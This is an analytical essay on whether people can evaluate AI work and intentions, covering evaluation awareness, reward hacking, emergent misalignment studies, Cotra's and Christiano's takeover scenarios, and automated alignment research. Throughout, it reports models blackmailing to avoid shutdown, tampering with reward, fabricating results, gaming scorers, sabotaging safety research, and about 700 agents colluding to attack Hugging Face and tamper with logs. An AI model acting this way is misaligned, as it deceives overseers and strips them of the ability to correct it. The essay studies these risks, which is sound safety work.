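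Auditors can start by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. Another method is to suppress the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test and then repeat the audit. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. This suggests that the ordinary audit was somewhat too favourable. However, the estimate depends on finding the right internal patterns, and the false admissions in AuditBench show that altering a model's activations can itself produce misleading behaviour.

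Developers can also try to remove what makes a model suspect it is being tested. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a training dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect tests. The finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. If its good behaviour had depended mostly on suspicion, its scores should have got worse. Leike concludes that evaluation awareness played a fairly small part in the improvements of 2025, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models. That conclusion predates Mythos 5.2, so it may no longer hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its main limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

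### What would a favourable verdict allow?

Knowing that a system means well would not show that its work is right. Suppose people are 95% sure that a system has good intentions, and that a well-meaning system of its kind gives correct answers to 70% of the questions they cannot judge. If they assume that a badly intentioned system gives no correct answers, they can expect correct answers about 67% of the time. Becoming 99% sure of its intentions would raise this only to about 69%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the system's competence, which they would have to assess in some other way.

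A favourable verdict on the system's intentions would make its work easier to check, however. Reviewers could look for ordinary mistakes instead of flaws designed to get past them, the case that most worried Wentworth. They could ask the system which steps it was least sure of and spend their limited time on those. They could also have it explain its work more clearly, with less reason to fear that the explanation would steer them away from a fault.

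A system with good intentions can still make convincing mistakes, so an audit that finds good intentions doesn't make it safe to keep training the system on the approval of evaluators who can't reliably judge its work. Further training might also make the system less honest, so developers would have to repeat the audit after each round.

Current verdicts are more limited than this. Anthropic's "low" rating refers to the risk of catastrophic harm, which also depends on what its models can do and what safeguards surround them. According to the blogger thezvi, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, questioned the method behind the August report but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts the same rating for the newest model but complains that such judgements ultimately come down to "vibes". Accepting the rating does not by itself give anyone a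 reason to rely on the model's unchecked proofs.

The evidence also comes from systems whose behaviour people can mostly still follow. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as expecting that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. An auditor would then struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar action was helpful, and people would have the same difficulty judging a model's intentions as judging its work.

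Patients can trust an honest surgeon partly because other patients have survived the same operation. Work that nobody has been able to check has no such record, and even a well-meaning system can offer only its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, so developers would need to test those estimates on questions with known answers before relying on them.

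## Does exploiting mistaken raters produce cosmetic faults or dangerous ones?

Evaluators who can't reliably judge a model's work or intentions will sometimes reward faults by mistake. A padded summary wastes a reader's time, but a model that tampers with its own scores could make every later check on it worthless. Researchers disagree about whether training that rewards padding and flattery also makes tampering more likely.

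### From padding to tampering

The program that finds the largest sum can illustrate the range:

| Fault | Example | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and flattery | The model adds needless comments because evaluators like them | Evaluators share a taste for something useless |
| Confident error in consequential work | A bank relies on the program, which still has the negative-number bug | People act on work that nobody has checked properly |
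| Concealment | The model deletes the test that would have exposed the bug | The model can affect what evaluators see |
| Seeking power over the source of reward | The model rewrites the scoring program, or pressures the people who run it | The model can reach whatever sets its reward, and its cheating extends beyond the task it was given |

Even if a model doesn't change, its faults can go from padding to consequential errors as people give it more important work. For example, a bug that is a nuisance in a student's homework is a serious problem in a bank's software.

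To conceal faults, a model must act to change the evidence raters see. Lang and colleagues' agent, which hid its installation errors, could learn to do this without planning to deceive. Deliberate concealment also requires the model to know that its work is faulty, so a model that gets better at finding its own mistakes also becomes better able to hide them.

Seeking power over the source of reward also requires some way to influence the scores, and the model has to use it. Long tasks, wide access to computer systems and knowledge of how its training works make this easier. These faults don't have to appear in order, since a model with access to a badly protected scoring file might tamper with it without ever having flattered anyone.

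Some AI agents already conceal their actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed their most capable internal models. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, or whether mistaken ratings caused it.

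### Cotra's argument that models will play for reward

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, gave the best-known argument for danger in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagines a company that trains one powerful model on human feedback and other measures of performance:

1. The company trains the model on many kinds of task until it can do scientific research by itself. It also trains away any bad behaviour that evaluators notice.
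2. The model becomes good at making creative plans, and it understands how people train it and what its evaluators tend to get wrong.
3. On some tasks, evaluators reward a falsehood more than the truth. The model earns most by being honest where honesty pays and deceiving people where it doesn't. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. The company puts many copies of the model to work. They speed up research so much that people can no longer follow the details, and start rewarding broad results such as rising profits.
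5. Eventually the copies can get more reward by seizing control of it than by continuing to please people.

To illustrate the third step, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training the model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably get more reward by lying about it.

She accepts that white lies and flattery wouldn't be catastrophic in themselves, since students, employees and politicians behave like this all the time. She worries about the strategy behind them. If the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, the model has a reason to learn what those evaluators miss. If the company catches an early attempt to seize power and penalises it, the model may learn to wait for a better opportunity. As long as a few situations reward deception, an honest model receives less reward than one that deceives in those situations. Even if the company removed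 them all, the honest model would only do equally well.

The argument explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the second assumption plausible, but adopts the other two only to show what would happen without special countermeasures. She says she isn't confident in her conclusion even under these assumptions.

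The step from rewarded falsehoods to a general strategy is the most questionable. Suppose evaluators reward the honest answer on 98 of 100 training tasks. On the other two, which are both about politics, they reward flattery. Several different models would do well:

| What the model has learned | Tasks rewarded | What it might do if it could control its own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 98 | Leave them alone |
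| Tell the truth, but flatter people about politics | 100 | Leave them alone |
| Say what the evaluator believes | 100 | Leave them alone |
| Do whatever earns the most reward | 100 | Take control of them |

Training favors the last three over complete honesty, but nothing here makes it favor the most dangerous of them. A model can easily exploit two mistakes on one subject with a narrow habit. If evaluators made thousands of unrelated mistakes, the model would need thousands of such habits, and it might be easier to learn a general strategy of working out what earns reward. The variety of evaluators' mistakes could therefore matter as much as their number.

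### Christiano's scenario without malice

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how systems that aren't trying to control their rewards could still cause serious harm. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones persuade him. But trial and error can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured quickly, so society will pursue them more and more.

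Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The systems might do this at first by preventing crime, but later by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Companies would pursue profit in the same way, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

For a while, people could notice these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, this work would also become too difficult for people and would itself have to be done by trial and error, aimed at easily measured goals. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. In this scenario, many faults add up to serious harm while people lose the ability to correct them, even if each fault is no worse than flattery or a misleading statistic.

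OpenAI's GPT-4o update looks like an early stage of Christiano's scenario, because the company could still notice the problem and withdraw the update. Christiano expects early corrections to work, so the withdrawal is consistent with his view, but it isn't evidence that later corrections will fail.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, questions whether this part of the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its writer doesn't consider the objections decisive. The scenario requires society to pursue measurable goals far beyond the point where they match what people want. Audits, elections and investigative journalism exist partly to prevent this. They would have to fail in many places at once, which could happen if the same kind of systems shaped what auditors and voters see.

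The second part of Christiano's scenario is closer to Cotra's. Some systems might seek influence, and they would score well in training because doing a job well is a good way to gain it. If developers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed well behaved, they would reward influence-seekers for appearing so. Christiano says he doesn't know how often such systems would arise. They might be common, because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But developers improve their models gradually, so a model might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

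The worst outcome in his account is a collapse that people can't recover from, in which many automated systems fail together, perhaps during a war or natural disaster. He sees no clear boundary between a measure that has failed completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the measure.

Ordinary mistakes by human evaluators could encourage influence-seeking more directly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because they think it will be useful. For example, an evaluator might reward an agent for gaining access to more of a company's files, because access usually helps with the work. Training could then teach the agent to seek access even when access doesn't help.

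### Does training on reward make a model want reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained systems do not aim for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* examines this claim. Reward changes a model during training by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and this need not include any thought about reward.

Suppose developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot earns its reward exactly when the rubbish goes in, so training equally favours a robot that cares about tidying and one that cares about reward. A robot that cares about tidying also has a reason not to seize its own reward button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about and leave the rubbish on the floor. Similarly, natural selection favoured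 people who had more surviving descendants, but people mostly want things like food and friendship.

If this is right, a model that earns reward by flattering people about politics may learn only to do that. This would be annoying, but much safer than learning a general desire for reward.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The robot is also a poor model of today's systems in one respect, because language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, often reasoned about how its work would be scored.

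Such reasoning doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program may just have found an easy way to finish the task. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to give models a choice between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing it.

Cotra also thinks a model could be dangerous without wanting reward. She expects a model with almost any ambitious aim to achieve more of what it wants once people can no longer control it. She uses the evolutionary comparison herself, to argue that training could leave a model with motives that nobody intended. Turner's objection therefore rules out a takeover motivated by reward, but not one motivated by some other ambitious aim. That second kind of takeover depends on whether training produces ambitious, long-term aims. Training on long projects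 could plausibly encourage them, but a model might instead learn thousands of narrow habits and have no such aims.

### Can developers train the faults away?

Jan Leike's evidence favours a more optimistic view. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes worrying behaviour in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 deceived evaluators at high rates, and its o3 often lied. Most of the models would readily blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Developers made later models better behaved, partly through simple additions to the training data, even as they continued to increase reinforcement learning.

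This counts against the simple prediction that more training on imperfect rewards steadily worsens behaviour. It is weaker evidence against Cotra, who predicted that ordinary training would fix most visible faults, even in a model still playing the training game. She expects optimists and pessimists to cite the same results for years without agreeing. She may be right, but this also means that good behaviour in tests can hardly count against her argument. People should therefore be more cautious about relying on either her argument or the tests.

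Leike adds that it would be just as easy to train an equally capable but malicious version of Claude. Simple interventions can make a model's behaviour much better or much worse, so they work best when developers can tell which effect they are having.

### Does learning to cheat make a model worse elsewhere?

Experiments can test part of the disagreement. If models learn only narrow habits, learning to cheat on one task shouldn't affect how they behave on unrelated ones.

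In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained Claude models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming them, starting with flattery. The models then had a chance to change their own reward function, and did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is the most direct evidence that flattery can lead to tampering, but it also suggests that this is rare, even after training designed to encourage it.

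Taylor and colleagues (2025) reported in *School of Reward Hacks* that models trained on demonstrations of cheating on harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. OpenAI found a weaker effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its reward-hacking versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o scored 0% on the main misalignment test, and the company looked for subtler problems with separate tests of deception.

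MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) brought this research closer to real training by using Anthropic's production coding environments. Their models learned about possible hacks from prompts or from documents the researchers had written, and then learned to use those hacks through reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

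The researchers then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but its behaviour elsewhere no longer got worse. This suggests that when cheating is against the rules, a model that learns to cheat may also learn to behave like a system that breaks rules in general.

Two groups have tried to reproduce these results with open models, and their findings disagree:

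| Study | Models | Did cheating spread to other misbehaviour? | Did permission to cheat help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Yes | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Inconsistently | No clear benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems that the models could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs.

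The misaligned behaviour varied a lot. The worst runs with these prompts had average misalignment scores between 4.0% and 6.4%. One small model that learned about the hacks from documents reached 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which an AI trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The model did so 65% of the time. The largest model became only slightly more misaligned in the prompted runs, and it became less misaligned in a set-up that combined the prompts with the documents.

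Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model used blackmail to stop the installation of a system that could detect its misalignment. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

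They also tested whether they could change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. Its answers then favoured hacking, even when people challenged it. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models not trained on the documents. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

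*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model that seems fixed in ordinary tests might still behave badly when a trigger appears.

### How much of this applies to human raters?

In the reinforcement learning experiments on coding, the reward came from automatic tests, and the researchers had told the models how to cheat. By contrast, a model trained on human approval may not detect that it is doing anything wrong. Wen and colleagues' small programming model, for example, may not have detected the faults in its convincing programs.

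Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an association the model already has between reward hacking and misalignment. If they are right, sincere mistakes that happen to fool evaluators should spread much less than deliberate deception. A model that invents evidence because it knows the evaluator won't check might class its own behavior as cheating, but it has no reason to do so when it mistakes a wrong proof for a correct one.

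This would make the danger grow with capability. More capable models are better at detecting when an evaluator is wrong, so more of their rewarded mistakes would be deliberate. The experiments don't test this prediction, because none of them varies whether the model detects that it has fooled a human evaluator. A study could test it by rewarding the same wrong answers in one model that can detect the errors and in another that can't.

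Giving a model permission to cheat would also solve only part of the problem when the raters are human. It might stop rewarded mistakes from leading to sabotage or blackmail, but the model would still learn to give convincing wrong answers. A bank that relied on one of them would lose just as much money.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

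Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the evaluation, according to Greenblatt's summary. They then spent several days working together to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

This behaviour includes concealment and attempts to gain power over the source of reward, so the faults of current systems aren't all cosmetic. But a program set the scores, and the investigation doesn't show that mistaken human ratings taught the agents to behave this way. The case shows how far capable agents may go to influence a score, which is only indirect evidence about human raters but still a reason to worry about what agents would do if people set the score.

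The agents' motives are also open to interpretation. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This fits Turner's view, because it requires no desire for reward outside the task. Either motive would have led to the same attack on Hugging Face, but agents that only want to finish a task should lose interest in the scorer once the task is over, while agents that want reward in general should look for other opportunities.

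### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without asking.

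Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. One possible explanation is that training rewarded finished work and graders missed some of the rules the model broke to finish it, which would fit the argument about mistaken evaluators. But OpenAI hadn't identified the cause when it announced the decision, so the case is not evidence that human ratings were responsible.

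The decision gives some support to the optimists, since OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public could use the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Such training should work best where graders can compare the model's account with a complete record of its actions. No such record exists for the model's reasons for trusting a research result that nobody else can check, so graders could again reward an account because it sounds honest.

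## Can people hand the problem to AI researchers whose work they can still check?

People could build an AI system about as good as they are at alignment research, check its research, and have it work out how to align a more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next system. This plan, called automated alignment research, may spare people from judging superhuman work because they would only have to assess research at roughly their own level.

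AI agents have already done well at alignment research when a score can measure success. It is much less clear whether people can judge research that has no such score, including the work of deciding whether the successor is safe.

### Leike's plan in 2022 and 2026

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike described the first AI system for alignment research as a "minimal viable product", just good enough to help people make faster progress. It could be safer than a general-purpose system because it wouldn't need to set its own goals, remember past work or connect to the internet. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned, since people would discard any research they couldn't rigorously evaluate. But Leike warned that its research would need especially close scrutiny. The research would shape the next generation of AI systems, so a misaligned system could use it to gain power.

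He also replied to people who doubt that anyone could check such research. He argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find its own solution. This shows that the difficulty of checking would affect human research too, but not that people can check alignment research reliably.

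By January 2026 Leike thought the system was close. His *Alignment is not solved* sets the goal of a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects researchers to understand its work because it would be in their own field. He argues that if people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, this model could too. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

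Leike thinks that researchers can already measure progress in several areas:

- For scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and training on a model's own labels, they can use the performance gap recovered.
- For the alignment of released models, they can use automated audits.
- For AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned system, they can have other AI systems attack the safeguards.

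Elsewhere, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise their work against it, and revising the rubric until it is hard to exploit. Agents may still lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. To compensate, he proposes having them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication should catch lucky results, but it won't reveal a false assumption that every replication shares.

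### Agents that improved weak-to-strong training

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 one of these measurable problems. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to judge chat replies, using labels from a model with 0.5 billion. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum.

The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents' result is impressive by comparison, though they were free to invent new methods while the researchers were adapting earlier ones.

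The agents never received the correct labels, but they could send their model's predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score. They found several ways to game this score. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to have the model judge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they detected and disqualified the entries.

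The methods only partly carried over to new settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, still about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point and could have been noise. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the model, and they tried only one method. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. That is a serious limitation for methods meant to help people supervise much more capable systems.

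The result does support Leike on one point. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to think of them. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Agents that trained away ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, they gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model.

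The agents worked to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

They then combined the results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

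The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost all the automated audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. People therefore contributed a lot to the agents' success by choosing a varied set of tests.

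Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the human researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and improve it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

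Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the system that approved their code. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor used the same model as the agents, though, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

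In the test closest to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had used only about 2,400 training examples to raise that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 had been working to improve scores on this kind of audit, the result could overstate how well aligned the model had become. The experiment also covered only the ten known faults.

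An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better, because agents can work on a fault this way only after somebody has noticed it and built tests for it.

### A convincing safety assessment that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. To move from one generation to the next, people need an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to be scheming. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because it isn't safe to give the system a chance to do serious harm. Deciding how much that evidence shows about the new system is a fuzzy task, and experts may judge it badly.

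Human researchers make such mistakes too, but agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't expect from a person. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The error would be easy to correct, but a reviewer might never think to look for it.

As in the earlier example, training also selects for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed papers. Eighty contain obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 contain subtle errors, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch the errors in 74 of the 100 papers. If training on their verdicts removes the obvious errors, they catch the errors in only 2 of the 20 papers that are still flawed.

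The number of flawed papers that pass review falls from 26 to 18, but anyone who relied on the reviewers' earlier record would expect only about five.

Agents may eventually choose the measures of success as well. At present, people define a measure, such as the performance gap recovered, and agents try to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent proposed a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw would affect all later research that used it.

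### Ten studies with one false assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is careful and reports its results correctly. Suppose researchers start by putting the chance that a new system is scheming at 20%. They then read ten studies that looked for signs of scheming and found none. Each study would always clear a system that isn't scheming, and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to

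$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.02\%$$

But suppose all ten studies assume that the system can't tell a test from real use. If it can, a scheming system would behave well in every study, and the results wouldn't show whether it was scheming.

| How researchers treat the ten results | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| As independent evidence | 0.02% |
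| As sharing an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 2.5% |
| As sharing an assumption they know to be false | 20% |

A 10% doubt about one assumption makes the risk about 100 times higher than it seemed. More studies that rely on the same assumption hardly reduce it. After another 90, the risk would still be 2.4%, while a single equally informative study that didn't rely on the assumption would cut it to about 1.2%. Agents would therefore help much more by finding evidence that could fail for different reasons than by producing more papers.

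It is hard to know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI researchers, like AI graders, may share more of their mistakes than people do. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. The commenter also argues that all of research involves judgement, including deciding what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate the parts that depend on judgement and check only those.

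Reviewers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but they would have to trust its choice. They could also map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers sometimes do in safety cases, but this works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed. Debate and other methods that break a question into parts don't yet have a good way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

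Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often a safety assessment would go wrong like this, but they explain why success at raising benchmark scores is weak evidence that agents can produce a trustworthy assessment.

### Which alignment research can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to evaluate research, and thinks alignment involves all of them:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
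|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | See whether the number went up | Improving a benchmark score |
| Ordinary empirical science | Run experiments and test predictions | Finding out how training on easy tasks affects harder ones |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging a new theory of how AI could become dangerous |

Carlsmith is most hopeful about the empirical work. Alignment researchers can copy a model, alter it, read its activations and repeat an experiment thousands of times, which biologists can't do with their subjects. He is more worried about conceptual work, because people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone.

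He therefore suggests automating empirical research first and using it to learn how to evaluate conceptual research. For instance, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Much of the work needed to automate conceptual research might then be empirical.

A safety assessment predicts how an AI system will behave in situations that are too dangerous to test. Carlsmith points out that engineers make similar predictions about rockets and nuclear plants, relying more on detailed empirical understanding than on philosophy. This is a good reason to think the task is possible. But engineers have also learned from accidents, and people might not get another chance after a failed safety assessment of a very capable AI system.

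Wentworth and Christiano had earlier disagreed about whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal. Wentworth argued that evaluating work isn't easier than producing it when the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it. Christiano replied that this depends on the field. In mathematics, recognising good work is far easier than producing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

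Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions. Alignment doesn't yet have such definitions for its central concepts, so he expects evaluation there to stay hard. Christiano thought recognising a robust definition was much easier than coming up with one. If he is right, AI systems could help by proposing definitions for people to assess. People would still need to reject definitions that only seem robust. Neither Wentworth nor Christiano offered a measurement of how well people do this in alignment.

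### Is the hard part still ahead?

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks current models are fairly well aligned but still worries about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that overseeing systems less capable than people shouldn't be very hard, and that the difficulty is in overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Leike agrees that this problem is unsolved, and Transformer reports that both men think current models haven't yet tested it. Success with today's models is therefore consistent with the problem turning out to be either easy or hard.

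Hubinger accepts that the main hope is to use each aligned model to help align the next, and he gives this a reasonable chance of working. He worries most that a misaligned model would sabotage the work. It wouldn't need to be powerful enough to take over, because it could align its successor with its own aims and leave the takeover to that successor. It might do this through changes as simple as reversing the sign of an experimental result, which would take little written reasoning and so give a monitor little to catch.

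He also expects each step to get harder, because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially, which widens the gap between successive models. A critic objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but indices built from benchmark scores have risen in roughly a straight line. Neither directly measures how hard it is for one model to oversee the next, so resolving this part of the disagreement requires experiments on oversight itself.

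### What would each side count as evidence?

Leike said in 2022 that progress should eventually convince sceptics. He asked whether it would count if an AI system wrote papers on embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) that specialists considered real progress. Another example he gave was new findings about the inner workings of language models that other researchers found useful. He accepted that expert reviewers agreeing no more often than chance would be evidence against automating alignment research.

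Bowkis and colleagues object that wrong research can win specialists' approval, so they want tests with known answers, such as research projects that people have already finished. Wentworth would give more weight to a robust definition of a central alignment concept, because he thinks reliable evaluation depends on it. Christiano would ask, for each branch of alignment, how much easier it is to recognise good work than to produce it. Addressing Hubinger's concern would require evidence that overseers can catch mistakes and sabotage by systems more capable than they are.

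Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise that could start with current models. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. To test for correlated evidence, the first team could write ten studies that look sound but rest on the same false assumption, then ask the second team for a safety assessment. If the second team usually noticed the assumption, the case for handing over research would be stronger, at least for assumptions that people know how to plant. If it usually reported a risk close to 0.02%, developers would have reason not to rely on such assessments.
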